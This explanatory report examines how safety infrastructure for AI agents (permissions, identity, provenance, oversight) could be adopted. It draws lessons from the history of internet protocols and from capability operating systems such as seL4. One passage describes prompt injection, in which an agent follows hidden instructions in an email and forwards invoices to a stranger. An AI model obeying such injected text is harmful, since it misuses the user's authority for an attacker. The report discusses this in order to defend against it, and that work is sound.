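# Clean-slate and incrementally deployable safety architectures for AI ecosystems

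## What clean-slate and incremental design mean, and what decides adoption

AI agents are AI models that use tools to take actions such as sending email or running code. Their users rely on safety infrastructure around the models: permissions that limit what an agent may do, identities that show whose agent it is, records of where content came from, and ways to check and stop AI systems. Engineers can design this infrastructure from scratch, based on sound principles, or add it in steps to systems already in use.

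An agent that answers a user's email needs access to the mailbox, and the quick way to provide it is through the login systems that mail providers already run for people and their apps. Many of these use OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize a program to act on their account at another service without handing over the password. This works today but suits agents poorly. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, finds that unmodified OAuth leads either to impersonation, where the agent reuses the user's own token, or to fixed keys that grant far too much access. Narrower tokens also leave a gap. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that a token that lets an agent read documents and send email cannot express the rule that the agent must not combine the two to send confidential files to an outsider.

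A permission system built for agents could do better by naming the task, the allowed recipients and an expiry date. But it does nothing for the user until mail providers support it, and providers have little reason to support it until many agents use it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far favoured existing standards and technology. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a project at NIST's cybersecurity centre, which works with existing standards and commercially available technology. In a later post, NIST advised developers to build on existing identity standards.

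### Clean-slate, backward compatible, incrementally deployable

A clean-slate design does not have to work with the systems already in use. A backward compatible design works with older versions or systems. The usual definition of "incrementally deployable" comes from the Internet Architecture Board, the senior technical body behind the internet's standards. Its document *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218; Thaler and Aboba, 2008) applies the term to a protocol (a shared set of rules for exchanging data) whose early adopters gain some benefit even though the rest of the internet does not support it.

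A technology can be backward compatible without being incrementally deployable, and the reverse, though people often treat the two as the same. Multicast between networks lets a sender transmit one stream to many receivers, with routers making the copies along the way. It is broadly backward compatible, because a router that supports it still carries ordinary traffic. But every router between the sender and a receiver had to support it, and a network that adopted it alone gained almost nothing. SSH, a program for logging in to a distant computer over an encrypted connection, is incrementally deployable but not backward compatible. An SSH client cannot talk to a server that runs only telnet, the unencrypted program it replaced. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) explains that an organisation that switched its own machines still got the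 full benefit almost at once, because staff mostly log in to their own organisation's servers.

The networking researchers Jennifer Rexford and Constantine Dovrolis debated whether clean-slate work is worth doing. Rexford argued that many of the internet's security problems go back to early decisions, such as weak notions of identity, that patches may never fix, and that a design free of today's constraints at least shows what to aim for. Dovrolis answered that a new architecture's added value has to exceed the cost of switching, and that it would probably contain more bugs than one that engineers had been debugging for thirty years. Rexford allows that some clean-slate designs may have an incremental path to deployment, so the dispute is over how many do. A system can be both clean-slate and incrementally deployable, because the first term describes how designers arrive at it and the second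 describes what happens to the people who adopt it first.

### The parts of AI safety infrastructure and their vocabulary

Agent permissions determine which actions an agent may take. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a permission, which is one specific allowed operation, from a grant, which passes part of the user's authority to the agent under stated conditions, and from an approval, where a person confirms a sensitive step. Agent identity establishes which agent is acting and for whom, but not what it is permitted to do. A mail server may be able to identify the agent calling it but not determine whether the user wanted this message sent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction between authentication and authorization. Provenance is a checkable record of where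 a piece of content came from and how it was changed. Oversight arrangements are the logs, reports, outside tests, halt procedures and verification that people use to check and stop AI systems.

Identity and provenance rely heavily on digital signatures. A signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The signer's software computes a short value from the secret key and a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the secret key produced that value and that nobody has altered the message since. A signature does not show that the message is true or who the signer is. To identify the signer, an issuer that others trust can sign a certificate stating that a particular public key belongs to a particular name.

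Most software runs with ambient authority, meaning power that a program has because of who runs it, whether or not its current task needs that power. A capability, by contrast, is an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants specific rights to it, such as the right to read one folder. (Here the word does not refer to an AI model's skill.) An agent with full access to a mailbox might open a message with hidden instructions to forward the month's invoices to a stranger. In this attack, called prompt injection, the agent may follow instructions in material it reads as if its user had given them. If it does, it becomes a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone has tricked into using that authority for their own purpose. An agent that held only a capability to read one folder could still be tricked, but it could not send anything.

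### What the Internet Architecture Board found

Thaler and Aboba compared eight cases, including the web, SSH and multicast, to find what had mattered to initial success. Meeting a real need and being incrementally deployable mattered most. Open code and open specifications often decided between rivals that were otherwise evenly matched. Technical quality had little effect, and neither did security, since attackers tend to ignore a protocol until enough people use it. WEP, an early encryption scheme for wireless networks, spread even though it misused its cipher, because each network's owner could turn it on without coordinating with anyone else and there was no alternative.

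Wide use is therefore weak evidence that a safety mechanism protects anyone. Thaler and Aboba do think good design helps a protocol stay successful later, and they emphasize extensibility because it lets engineers repair early mistakes. The signs of failure are that no mainstream product implements a protocol, nobody deploys it, or nobody uses it. Every new protocol shows all of these signs on its first day, so they suggest waiting 5 to 10 years before judging whether it has failed.

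Agent systems are still inside that window, but their installed base (the systems, software and habits that any replacement has to work with or displace) is growing much faster than the early internet's did. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, came out in November 2024. According to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), it had over 70,000 potential servers fifteen months later, while the internet took about two decades to reach that many connected computers.

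Eight cases that the board itself picked are thin evidence for a ranking, but a larger statistical study points mostly the same way. *Network Technology Adoption* (Guérin, 2018) reports on about 250 internet standards that researchers sorted into successes and failures. Standards were more likely to fail if they faced an incumbent or lacked backward compatibility with an earlier version, and more likely to succeed if they made other protocols more valuable. The exception is that improvements in security and scalability did raise the odds of success among protocols for routing and network operations. The board's pessimism about security may therefore apply more to technology that ordinary users and firms choose than to infrastructure that specialist operators run.

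The board returned to the subject nine years later in RFC 8170, *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017). The document starts from the choice that arises when a new system cannot work with the old one. One option is a flag day, a date on which everyone must switch. This is clean, but it becomes impractical once many independent parties have to move together. The other option is coexistence, in which both systems run side by side. Operators then pay to maintain both, and the old one may keep spreading.

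According to Thaler, a good transition plan starts with a survey of what people actually run, including non-standard variants. It explains the incentives of each party that has to act, and Thaler notes that planners can easily fall into wishful thinking here. It sets out phases with criteria for moving from one to the next, because nobody can impose a timetable on uncoordinated parties. It also includes a way to measure progress, a fallback if the change goes wrong, and a way to reach people who never read standards documents.

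Coexistence also creates security risks. Running two protocols, in Thaler's phrase, "doubles the attack surface", the set of points at which an attacker can try to get in. An attacker can pick the weaker system wherever both are available. In a downgrade attack, the attacker interferes while two parties are agreeing which system to use, pretends that one side does not understand the stronger one, and so pushes both onto the weaker. MCP already has a coexistence problem. Its November 2025 version introduced a new way for agent software to register with servers and kept the old way as a fallback for compatibility. Bucknall and colleagues cite a test of servers that control access, in which 96.6% had a flaw in how they handled the old method.

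### A simple model of adoption

A small model makes these findings easier to apply. Let s be the benefit a party gets from adopting alone, n the further benefit it would get if everyone adopted, x the share that has adopted so far, and c the cost. The party adopts when

s + n·x > c

Rearranging this shows that adopting is worthwhile for everyone else once the share of adopters, x, exceeds the critical mass, (c − s)/n. With c = 10 and n = 25, the critical mass is 40% if adopting alone brings nothing (s = 0) and 24% if s = 4. If s = 12, the benefit exceeds the cost even for the first adopter, so there is no threshold. These numbers are illustrative. The model is a linear version of the one Ozment and Schechter use, and they prefer a curve on which later adopters add less and less.

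With s = 0, everyone would be 15 units better off if all adopted, but nobody adopts first. Making the finished system more attractive by doubling n to 50 halves the critical mass to 20%, but the first adopter still gets no benefit for a cost of 10. *On incremental deployability* (2018) points out that engineers have tried both to raise the benefits of universal deployment and to lower the barrier for early adopters, and that neither approach guarantees adoption in general. The paper studies a different remedy, a vote that commits all the parties to adopt together.

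Real parties differ in s, which can help or hurt adoption. Suppose 10% of them have s = 12, another 20% have s = 8, and the remaining 70% have s = 4. The first group adopts immediately. This raises the middle group's benefit to 8 + 2.5 = 10.5, just above the cost, so it adopts too. With 30% adopting, the last group's benefit rises to 4 + 7.5 = 11.5, and it follows. But if the middle group had s = 7, its benefit would reach only 9.5, below the cost, and adoption would stop at 10%. A small difference in one group thus determines whether everyone adopts or only 10% do, and it seems unlikely that anyone could measure s and n precisely enough to predict the result. Guérin similarly concludes that such models can show obstacles and broad trends but don't provide a recipe for a design.

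Governments and large firms can change the conditions for adoption. A subsidy of 4 reduces c to 6 and, with s = 0, lowers the critical mass from 40% to 24%. A fine of 4 on those who stay out lowers the threshold by the same amount, but the holdouts pay instead of the treasury. Both incentives have to be large enough. Tax breaks and mandates for IPv6, the replacement for the internet's addressing protocol, were mostly too weak to drive much deployment. A partial mandate raises x and leaves the threshold unchanged. Compelling 30% of the parties to adopt is enough when s = 4 but too little when s = 0. Ozment and Schechter add bundling, in which designers raise s by packaging the new system with something that early adopters want anyway.

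A dominant firm can sometimes do all this by itself. If it runs 45% of the systems in question, communication among them yields 25 × 0.45 = 11.25, which is more than the cost, so the firm adopts without waiting for anyone and takes the population past the 40% mark. A dominant firm can also block adoption. When s = 0, a firm with more than 60% of the systems can keep adoption below critical mass indefinitely by not adopting. Large firms also set defaults, and browser warnings about unencrypted pages were one reason websites finally moved to encryption.

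### Adoption is not protection

A design can be widely adopted and still protect relatively few exchanges. If both ends of an exchange must take part, and a fraction x of parties, spread at random, has adopted the design, the share of exchanges protected is x². That share is under 6% at 24% adoption, 25% at 50%, and half at about 71%. If a third party on the path must also cooperate, the share is x³, or about 36% when 71% of each group has adopted.

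Explicit Congestion Notification, which lets routers signal that a link is congested before they start dropping data, needs all three. Its first rollout failed in the early 2000s, partly because some home routers crashed when they received the new signals. Linux and Windows servers later began to accept it by default when a client requested it. Support among the million most popular websites rose from near zero in 2008 to 65% in late 2014, according to Thaler. But server support has no effect unless clients request it, and in 2017 engineers were still working to make clients do so by default, hoping this would give network operators a reason to support it too.

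The x² rule assumes that adopters are scattered at random, but they seldom are. SSH did far better than x² because whole organisations switched together and most of their connections were internal. Traffic also tends to concentrate on a few large services, so if those adopt early, the share of protected exchanges exceeds the share of parties that have adopted. An attacker who picks targets makes partial adoption less protective, by going after parties that have not adopted or by forcing a downgrade where both systems are still running.

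Signatures are also harder to rely on when only some people use them, as Ozment and Schechter illustrate with email. Bob checks signatures and receives an unsigned message under Alice's name. If everyone signed, he could treat it as a forgery. As long as some honest people do not sign, he cannot tell whether Alice is one of them. Accepting unsigned mail loses most of the benefit of checking, but rejecting it cuts him off from everyone who has not adopted. In the model, rejection adds a penalty that shrinks as others join. Suppose it is 15 when nobody else signs and falls linearly to zero when everyone does. With s = 4, Bob then needs 4 + 25x to exceed 10 + 15(1 − x), and the critical mass rises from 24% to 52.5%. Ozment and Schechter propose a trustworthy public record of who has adopted, so that Bob can check whether Alice signs her mail. The same difficulty applies to any mark meant to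 separate genuine from fake, including provenance marks on AI-made content.

### Four questions for any proposal

The history and the arithmetic suggest four things to ask about any piece of safety infrastructure, whether its designers started afresh or not.

1. Who must change? One party acting alone is the easy case. Two ends, or two ends and everyone between them, is much harder.
2. Who pays? Adoption comes most easily when the parties that bear the cost also get the benefit. Costs include retraining, disrupted operations and changes to a business model as well as new software.
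3. What does one adopter gain alone? This is s, and if it exceeds the cost there is no critical mass to reach.
4. Does the safety property hold under partial adoption? Some mechanisms protect each adopter fully from the first day, some protect only pairs of adopters, and some protect hardly anyone until the old system is gone.

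## Replacing the internet's core protocols

### The flag day of 1983

On 1 January 1983 the ARPANET, the US military research network from which the internet grew, stopped carrying its original protocol, NCP. Its computers, or hosts, had to use TCP/IP, which the internet still runs on. IP carries addressed packets from network to network, and TCP turns them into a reliable connection. In Google's *Marking the birth of the modern-day Internet*, Vint Cerf, who co-designed both, says 400 hosts had to switch. That month's official host list has only 200 ARPANET addresses, plus 128 on other networks, according to BTW Media's *the flag day that changed authority governance after tcp ip cutover*, a history that draws on the network's newsletters and test reports.

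The US Defense Department could compel these hosts to move from NCP to TCP/IP. Postel (1981), in *NCP/TCP Transition Plan*, told their operators that the department had adopted TCP/IP for all its packet networks. The department also controlled the switches that carried every packet. Fidelman (2013), in *the Jan 1 1983 cutover to TCP/IP on the ARPAnet*, quotes Andy Malis, the engineer who wrote the enforcement code, a simple filter that dropped NCP packets unless the host was on an exemption list.

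The move away from NCP took more than a year, although the term "flag day" suggests an overnight change. Under Postel's plan, each site was to start by January 1982. During the transition, relay machines that ran both protocols passed mail, files and logins between old hosts and new ones. In October 1982 the operators blocked NCP for four hours as a test, and they scheduled 24-hour rehearsals for November and December. These let sites find out which of their services still depended on NCP. After the deadline the operators kept NCP working for 44 addresses or ports, most of them only until 1 February. BTW Media reports that in a test at the start of February, only 115 of the 200 ARPANET addresses accepted a remote login, though some of the others may have been switched off.

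The deadline had force because the department ran equipment that every site needed. It shifted the burden of delay from relay operators, who would otherwise have had to keep bridging the two protocols indefinitely, to sites that had not converted, which lost their connection. But the department could not enforce the deadline on connected networks that it did not run. Today's internet consists of more than 70,000 separately run networks, and nobody controls the switches in all of them. Like the ARPANET's operator, a company that runs a platform for AI agents can enforce a change on its own system, in this case by refusing outdated credentials, but not anywhere else.

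### IPv6 and network address translation

IPv4, the version of IP that the ARPANET adopted, has 32-bit addresses, so it can provide about 4.3 billion of them. In 1990 engineers forecast that the blocks of addresses meant for mid-sized networks would run out by 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's standards, delayed the shortage by allocating addresses in blocks of more flexible sizes. In 1995 it published a successor, IPv6, with 128-bit addresses. *The IPv6 transition* (2024), from APNIC, the registry that allocates addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, describes IPv6 as little more than IPv4 with bigger addresses, and no faster, more versatile or more secure.

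IPv6's longer addresses alone were enough to make it incompatible with IPv4. A machine that has only IPv4 cannot exchange packets directly with one that has only IPv6, so adopters have to run both, which is called dual stack. The planners expected everyone to add IPv6 and then retire IPv4 before its addresses ran out. But early adopters had the expense of running a second protocol and could reach almost nobody new, because everyone already had IPv4. Application developers had little reason to support IPv6 until operating systems did, operating system makers until internet providers did, and providers until there were applications to use it.

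Network address translation (NAT), which Paul Tsuchiya and Tony Eng proposed in 1993, lets many devices share one IPv4 address. Inside a home, each device has a private address that other homes reuse. When a laptop contacts a website, the home router replaces the laptop's private address with the home's single public one. It also gives the connection a port number, a 16-bit label in the packet, and records the port and device in a table. When the reply arrives, the router looks up the port and sends the packet to the laptop. The website receives ordinary IPv4 traffic and needs no changes.

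A network that installs NAT needs fewer addresses right away, even if no other network installs it. In the adoption model, its benefit from adopting alone exceeds the cost. But others bear part of that cost. A device behind a NAT normally cannot receive a connection it did not start, so developers of calling and gaming software had to build workarounds. The IETF made this worse by resisting standards for NAT, partly because it feared legitimising it. NAT spread anyway, and products behaved differently, so software had to detect how each one behaved.

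NAT also weakened the case for IPv6. By late 2024, some 20 billion devices were sharing about 3 billion visible IPv4 addresses. An address cost $30 to $40, and APNIC saw no sign of a scarcity premium in that price. The growth of IPv6 also reduces the pressure to switch, since every connection that moves to it frees IPv4 capacity for those who remain. Each new adopter therefore makes it cheaper to stay on IPv4, as well as making IPv6 more attractive as the simple adoption model predicts. This may be one reason why IPv6 has grown slowly without reaching a tipping point.

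Early attempts to give isolated IPv6 users some immediate benefit backfired. Engineers built automatic tunnels, which wrap IPv6 packets inside IPv4 ones to cross older networks. One, 6to4, failed in 20 to 30% of connections, largely because firewalls did not recognise its packets and dropped them. Another, Teredo, failed in about 40%, and IPv6 itself got some of the blame for these failures.

IPv6 adoption picked up after 2011, when the central pool of unallocated IPv4 addresses ran out. Fourth-generation mobile networks also allowed operators to run both protocols at no extra cost. Website operators also feared that if they turned on IPv6, visitors with faulty IPv6 connections would go to a competitor. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes the internet's development, therefore persuaded rival companies to turn it on together, for one day in June 2011 and permanently a year later.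 Thaler credits the joint timing with reducing the risk to each company. All of them had planned to switch back after the trial day, but some found no problems and left IPv6 on. The share of users on IPv6 rose from 0.5% in 2012 to 17.4% at the start of 2018. Newer networks with few IPv4 addresses, such as the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio, had the most to gain.

*18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of Google's users who reach it over IPv6 first passed 50% on 28 March 2026. That was three decades after the first IPv6 specification. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives a lower worldwide figure of 42% for April, because it weights each country by its number of internet users. Adoption varied widely between countries, with France at 73% and India at 72%, but Spain at 10% and Egypt at 4%. Brazil reached 60% in October, according to Telecompaper's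 *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6*.

IPv6 use lags behind its availability. In China, 77% of internet users were active on IPv6 in December 2025, but it carried under 35% of traffic in June 2026, according to the state news agency Xinhua (宫, 2026, *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿*). Website support is also incomplete, and estimates vary with the sample. Common Crawl's *Is one vantage point enough?* (2026) tested the top million web hosts from five places and could reach 31.7% of them over IPv6 from all five. A broader crawl of 5.3 million hosts found that 54% supported both IPv4 and IPv6. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* attributes much of the growth in IPv6 support to hosting and cloud companies that provide it without site owners having to do anything.

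In 2024 APNIC extrapolated the recent trend in IPv6 adoption linearly and projected full adoption in late 2045. It asked what purpose unique addresses for every device still served if the internet could manage without them for thirty years. In a 2026 article, APNIC rejected the claim that IPv6 had failed, arguing that providers had sensibly got what they could from their existing investments. IPv6 now supplies addresses to networks that need them, but the plan was to retire IPv4, and a site that dropped IPv4 today would lose roughly half its visitors.

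Running both protocols also hides faults. When IPv6 breaks, software quietly falls back to IPv4, so people may not notice the problem. Nick Buraglio, an engineer at the US Energy Department's research network, makes this point in ARIN's *The Nine Lives of an Early Adopter* (2026) and argues against running two protocols indefinitely.

### Clean-slate research and the 2010 debate

By the mid-2000s, many networking researchers thought the internet's core had become too hard to change. The US National Science Foundation responded with the Future Internet Design (FIND) programme, which funded researchers to ask what they would build if they could start again. GENI, a shared testbed, was meant to let them try several new networks side by side on the same equipment. The Future Internet Architecture programme followed in 2010 and paid larger teams to build working prototypes.

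The designs changed much more than the length of addresses. Named Data Networking let a computer request content by name from any machine holding a copy. MobilityFirst separated a device's identity from its location, so a phone could keep its connections as it moved between networks. XIA let a packet carry several kinds of address at once, including fallbacks for routers that did not support the newest kind.

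In *Future Internet Architecture*, Rexford and Dovrolis (2010) debated whether clean-slate research was worthwhile. Rexford argued for it partly because engineers had built the internet faster than anyone had learned to explain it, and courses taught existing protocols because the field had few general principles. Researchers who set deployment aside for a while could ask whether a network might route requests by the name of a service, or make identities impossible to forge. They might also learn that some weaknesses should stay because fixing them would sacrifice a strength elsewhere. She wanted to judge the research by how much it deepened understanding, and thought deployment was sometimes secondary.

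She wanted to go beyond paper designs, because building and running a system exposes problems that nobody predicted. When people doubted that anything could displace the internet, she pointed out that the internet had largely displaced the telephone network, which most people had once thought inconceivable.

Dovrolis judged clean-slate research by whether its designs would be adopted. He drew on the economics of network effects, which holds that a widely used but inferior technology will probably keep its place if switching takes any money or effort. To justify switching, a newcomer must offer a valuable service that the incumbent cannot provide even indirectly, and he had seen no such service from clean-slate research. Multicast, IPv6 and several schemes for guaranteed service quality had seen little deployment by then, while NAT and content delivery networks, which keep copies of popular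 content close to users, had spread because they worked with the internet as it was.

He thought testbeds could not settle the matter. They would show that a design ran, but earlier designs had also run and still failed for economic reasons. He was sceptical of promises of a trustworthy internet, since nobody can guarantee security against an open-ended set of threats, and a new design would bring its own bugs. He also saw a benefit in the core changing slowly. A stable IP gives the physical links below it and the applications above it something fixed to build on, so both can change quickly.

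Much of this disagreement comes from the two measures of success. Rexford would be satisfied with a design that taught engineers a great deal and then disappeared, while Dovrolis would call it an intellectual exercise. But they also had different expectations about adoption, which can be partly tested against what has happened since 2010.

### What became of the new designs

Rexford's best example of clean-slate thinking already in use was software-defined networking. In a conventional network, each router computes where to send packets. In software-defined networking, a central control program does this and sends forwarding rules to the switches. Some company, data-centre and backbone networks were using OpenFlow, an early version, in 2010. Google later ran the private network between its data centres this way.

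An operator can adopt software-defined networking without asking anyone, because the packets that leave its network are still ordinary IP. Rexford was therefore right that some clean-slate ideas can be deployed incrementally. The economics also fit Dovrolis's account, since the operator that pays for the change gets the benefit. Software-defined networking did not change the protocols between networks.

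SCION does change what happens between networks, so it is a harder test. On today's internet, each network decides where to send a packet next, and the sender has almost no control over the route. SCION gives the sender a choice of cryptographically verified paths, which prevents attackers from diverting traffic and lets the sender avoid networks it distrusts. *Internet Architecture Evolution* (Ribeiro, Pedrosa and colleagues, HotNets workshop, 2024) reports that over one hundred networks had registered with SCION and more than ten internet providers were selling it. Most production connections ran on SCION's own infrastructure, without ordinary internet routing underneath.

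Financial institutions adopted SCION first, and they required complete isolation from IP traffic. This comes close to Dovrolis's condition of a valuable service that the existing internet could not provide. Banks also exchange much of their sensitive data with one another, which probably helped because a fairly small group could get much of the benefit. The evidence is largely from people with a stake in SCION. A company that sells it supplied the registration count, and Adrian Perrig, one of its designers, gave the account of the banks' requirements. Even if the count is accurate, a hundred networks is a tiny share of more than 70,000.

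Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that, except for SCION, clean-slate designs had "little to no impact on the commercial Internet". They blame the need to replace or overhaul equipment everywhere, and each design's tendency to fix one flaw and leave the rest. They were arguing for a rival approach, but their conclusion matches what Dovrolis expected of whole new architectures. Dovrolis also listed IPv6 as a failure, but he judged it too early. He was writing fourteen or fifteen years after its publication, and it now reaches about half of users.

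His prediction about bugs is harder to check because few of the new designs have carried enough real traffic to reveal their bugs. The failures of the IPv6 tunnels suggest that he was right to worry, at least about the mechanisms that connect a new system to an old one.

### QUIC, a new protocol inside an old one

NATs and firewalls made it hard to replace TCP as well. Many of them handle only TCP and UDP, a much simpler protocol that adds little more than port numbers to a packet. A new transport protocol that ran directly on IP would fail for many users, even if their computer and the server both supported it.

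QUIC avoids the problem by travelling inside UDP packets, so a NAT rewrites the address and port as usual and passes the packet on. Like TCP, QUIC provides reliable delivery, but it sets up an encrypted connection with fewer exchanges. It also keeps streams of data apart, so a lost packet in one does not hold up the others. QUIC encrypts most of its control information, using keys that it agrees through TLS 1.3, the current version of the web's encryption protocol. Equipment along the way therefore cannot read those details and come to depend on them, so designers can change them later.

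Google could start deploying QUIC on its own because it made a popular browser and ran popular websites. QUIC runs in the application rather than the operating system, so Google could ship it with ordinary browser updates. If a network blocks UDP, the browser falls back to TCP. An attacker can force this fallback, but the TCP connection is normally also encrypted, so the user loses some speed but keeps their privacy. The IETF standardised QUIC in 2021, and HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's transfer protocol, runs on it.

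Travelling inside UDP is not enough by itself. Teredo did the same, but about 40% of its connections still failed because it had to let outside machines reach devices behind NATs, which NATs obstruct. A browser using QUIC starts the connection itself, which NATs allow, and can fall back on TCP if that fails. QUIC therefore needed changes at both ends but not in the network between them, and at first one company controlled both ends.

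### Designing for later change

QUIC's designers had to work around equipment they could not change. A more ambitious aim is a network with fewer such obstacles. *Architecting for Innovation* (Koponen, Shenker, Rexford and colleagues, 2011) proposes fixing as little as possible in advance, since nobody can predict what a network will need in thirty years. It identifies two parts that will always be hard to change: the routing between networks, because all networks have to agree on it, and applications, because there are too many to rewrite. IP is embedded in both, so even a change as simple as longer addresses meant changing applications, operating systems, routing and often hardware.

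The framework would standardise three interfaces. The first describes paths between networks without revealing how any network works inside. The second lets applications ask for what they need by name, without handling addresses. The third lets the victim of a traffic flood send the attacking machine a message telling it to stop. Everything else, including the packet format, could differ from network to network and change over time. But networks would first have to agree on a new way of routing between them, and the paper calls global agreement of that kind a very high barrier.

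Trotsky, a 2019 proposal, avoids that step by adding a layer on top of IP in which new architectures can run. Ribeiro and colleagues object that the new architecture then inherits IP's weaknesses. SCION on top of IP would still be open to diverted traffic and floods at the IP level, which would defeat the purpose of adopting it. They prefer translators at the borders between networks, and built a prototype that converts IP packets to SCION inside a fast programmable switch. In a test, two ordinary IP machines communicated across a SCION research network spanning several countries.

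Translation lets old and new machines communicate, but SCION protects their packets only on the SCION part of the route. Translation also gets harder as designs diverge. A request for named content has no direct equivalent in IP, and the team had not yet solved that case. Thaler warns that translation often handles differences in format smoothly but almost never differences in meaning.

Making a whole protocol easy to replace has worked better in practice. The designers of HTTP/2, the web's transfer protocol before HTTP/3, included few hooks for future extensions. They reasoned that releasing a new version would be easier than ensuring that every hook worked when someone needed it. A browser and a server agree on a version when they connect, and the designers had tested that mechanism by deploying several drafts. IPv6, by contrast, has extension options that often fail because equipment makers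 neglected them. Protocols for AI agents are young enough to follow HTTP/2's example, provided their developers release new versions often enough to keep version negotiation working.

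## Capability operating systems and hardware

Operating systems, like IP, are hard to replace because applications depend on them. On Windows, Unix, and Unix descendants such as Linux and macOS, a program normally starts with ambient authority over almost everything its user can reach. Since the 1970s, engineers have built systems that instead give each program individual capabilities.

### The confused compiler

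Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated programs into a form the machine could run, kept statistics on its own use in a file in a system directory. Tymshare let the compiler write to anything in that directory so that it could update this file. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output.

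The directory also held the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's licence and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written, but it became dangerous once the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and no way to indicate which one a request relied on. The obvious fixes don't work. The compiler cannot refuse every file in the system directory, because some users have legitimate access to files there. A list of forbidden files would need an update whenever someone added a sensitive one. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more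 than two, and authority over things other than files needed separate mechanisms.

In a capability system, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file but for nothing else in the directory. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. Someone who cannot write to the billing file has no such capability to pass, and so cannot mount the attack. The compiler therefore needs no rules about file names. A billing clerk who holds that capability could still pass it by accident. Some designers of agent software have borrowed this approach as a defence against prompt injection.

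### KeyKOS and EROS

Hardy was a senior architect at Key Logic, whose operating system KeyKOS grew out of work at Tymshare in the 1970s. KeyKOS programs reach everything through capabilities, even ordinary directories. Its designers found that their systems were usually smaller than conventional ones, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. They had feared that capabilities would fill most of the machine's storage.

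Hardy concluded that capabilities have to be the foundation of a system. Others had added them to traditional mechanisms and sometimes ended up with the drawbacks of both. He was describing his own company's product, but his argument for a clean slate is serious. As long as a program can still open files by name, anyone who tricks it can use its old authority.

Jonathan Shapiro and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania rebuilt the KeyKOS design for ordinary PCs as EROS. In 1999 they reported that EROS performed about as well as Linux on basic operations, which weakened the objection that capabilities are slow. But it remained a research system with few applications.

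### seL4 and its proof

seL4, from a research group in Sydney, combines capabilities with a mathematical proof that its code is correct. It is a microkernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, and seL4 keeps it to between 10,000 and 12,000 lines of code. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. Drivers, file systems and network software run outside seL4 as separate programs, each limited to the capabilities it holds.

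Klein (2009) describes the original proof. The team wrote an abstract specification of what each kernel operation should do, a detailed version of how it should do it, and the C code. Using software that checked every step, they proved that the C code does only what the detailed version allows, which in turn does only what the abstract one allows. The kernel therefore cannot crash, loop forever or suffer a buffer overflow, whatever the programs running on it do. But the proof assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, some low-level code and the hardware were correct, and it could not show that the specification described the right behaviour.

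Later proofs closed some of these gaps. According to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), an article by one of the kernel's creators, another tool proves the compiled program matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The team also proved that the kernel can stop programs from altering one another's data, reading it without permission or using up one another's memory.

The original seL4 proof covered 8,700 lines of C, was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. Nine of those went into tools and libraries for wider use, and the other 11 went into the proof specific to seL4. That was five times the 2.2 person-years the team spent designing and writing the kernel. Student projects and a port to another processor had already revealed 16 defects, and checking the C code against its specification revealed 144 more. Klein expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take about 6 person-years.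 But according to Heiser, the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A specification ten times as long would therefore take about a hundred times the work, unless engineers could divide it into parts and prove each one separately.

The limits of the proofs still matter in practice. For example, the proofs apply only when seL4 runs on a single processor core. In 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced the last of the main security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors. It also announced a release that fixed flaws in code and configurations that the proofs don't cover, several of which Anthropic had reported.

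Heiser reports that seL4 runs in national security systems and, since 2024, in electric cars from the Chinese manufacturer NIO. NIO counts more than 600,000 cars with its SkyOS software, but probably fewer run seL4, because SkyOS dates from 2022 and includes parts built on Android. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* reports that seL4 is also used in SureVoice, which air traffic and maritime controllers use to talk to pilots and ships' captains.

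seL4 can also run underneath older software. It can confine Linux to a virtual machine, a simulated computer that holds only the capabilities it needs. In a test for DARPA, the US military's research agency, professional hackers had full access to the camera feed of an unmanned helicopter and could crash the virtual machine that handled it. They could not compromise the flight. Engineers can therefore move the critical parts of a product onto seL4 first and leave the rest in Linux, although the software inside Linux is as vulnerable to attack as before.

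### Why Unix and Windows stayed

None of these systems displaced Unix or Windows, and the main reason seems to be a lack of applications rather than speed. Existing applications open files by name. To run one on a pure capability system, developers must rewrite it or build a layer that imitates Unix, and inside that layer the application has ambient authority again. Without applications, a system attracts few users, which gives developers little reason to write any, so a desktop user who switches alone gains almost nothing.

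seL4 also leaves most of the operating system for others to build. It has no file system, network software or device drivers, and Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". For more than a decade, building a good system on it took rare expertise. Most successful deployments came from companies that worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates of their university. In a keynote, *Will we ever have truly secure operating systems?* (Heiser, 2025), he acknowledged that the wider community had not produced a secure operating system on top of seL4.

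Heiser's group is now building an operating system, LionsOS, from small modules that engineers can replace separately. A second-year student wrote its driver for one network controller in 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same controller has 4,775. In tests on the same hardware, LionsOS needed less processing than Linux for each byte of network traffic. But it suits only devices whose designers know in advance which components will run. In 2025 Heiser said his group's work on a general-purpose system was in its "very early days".

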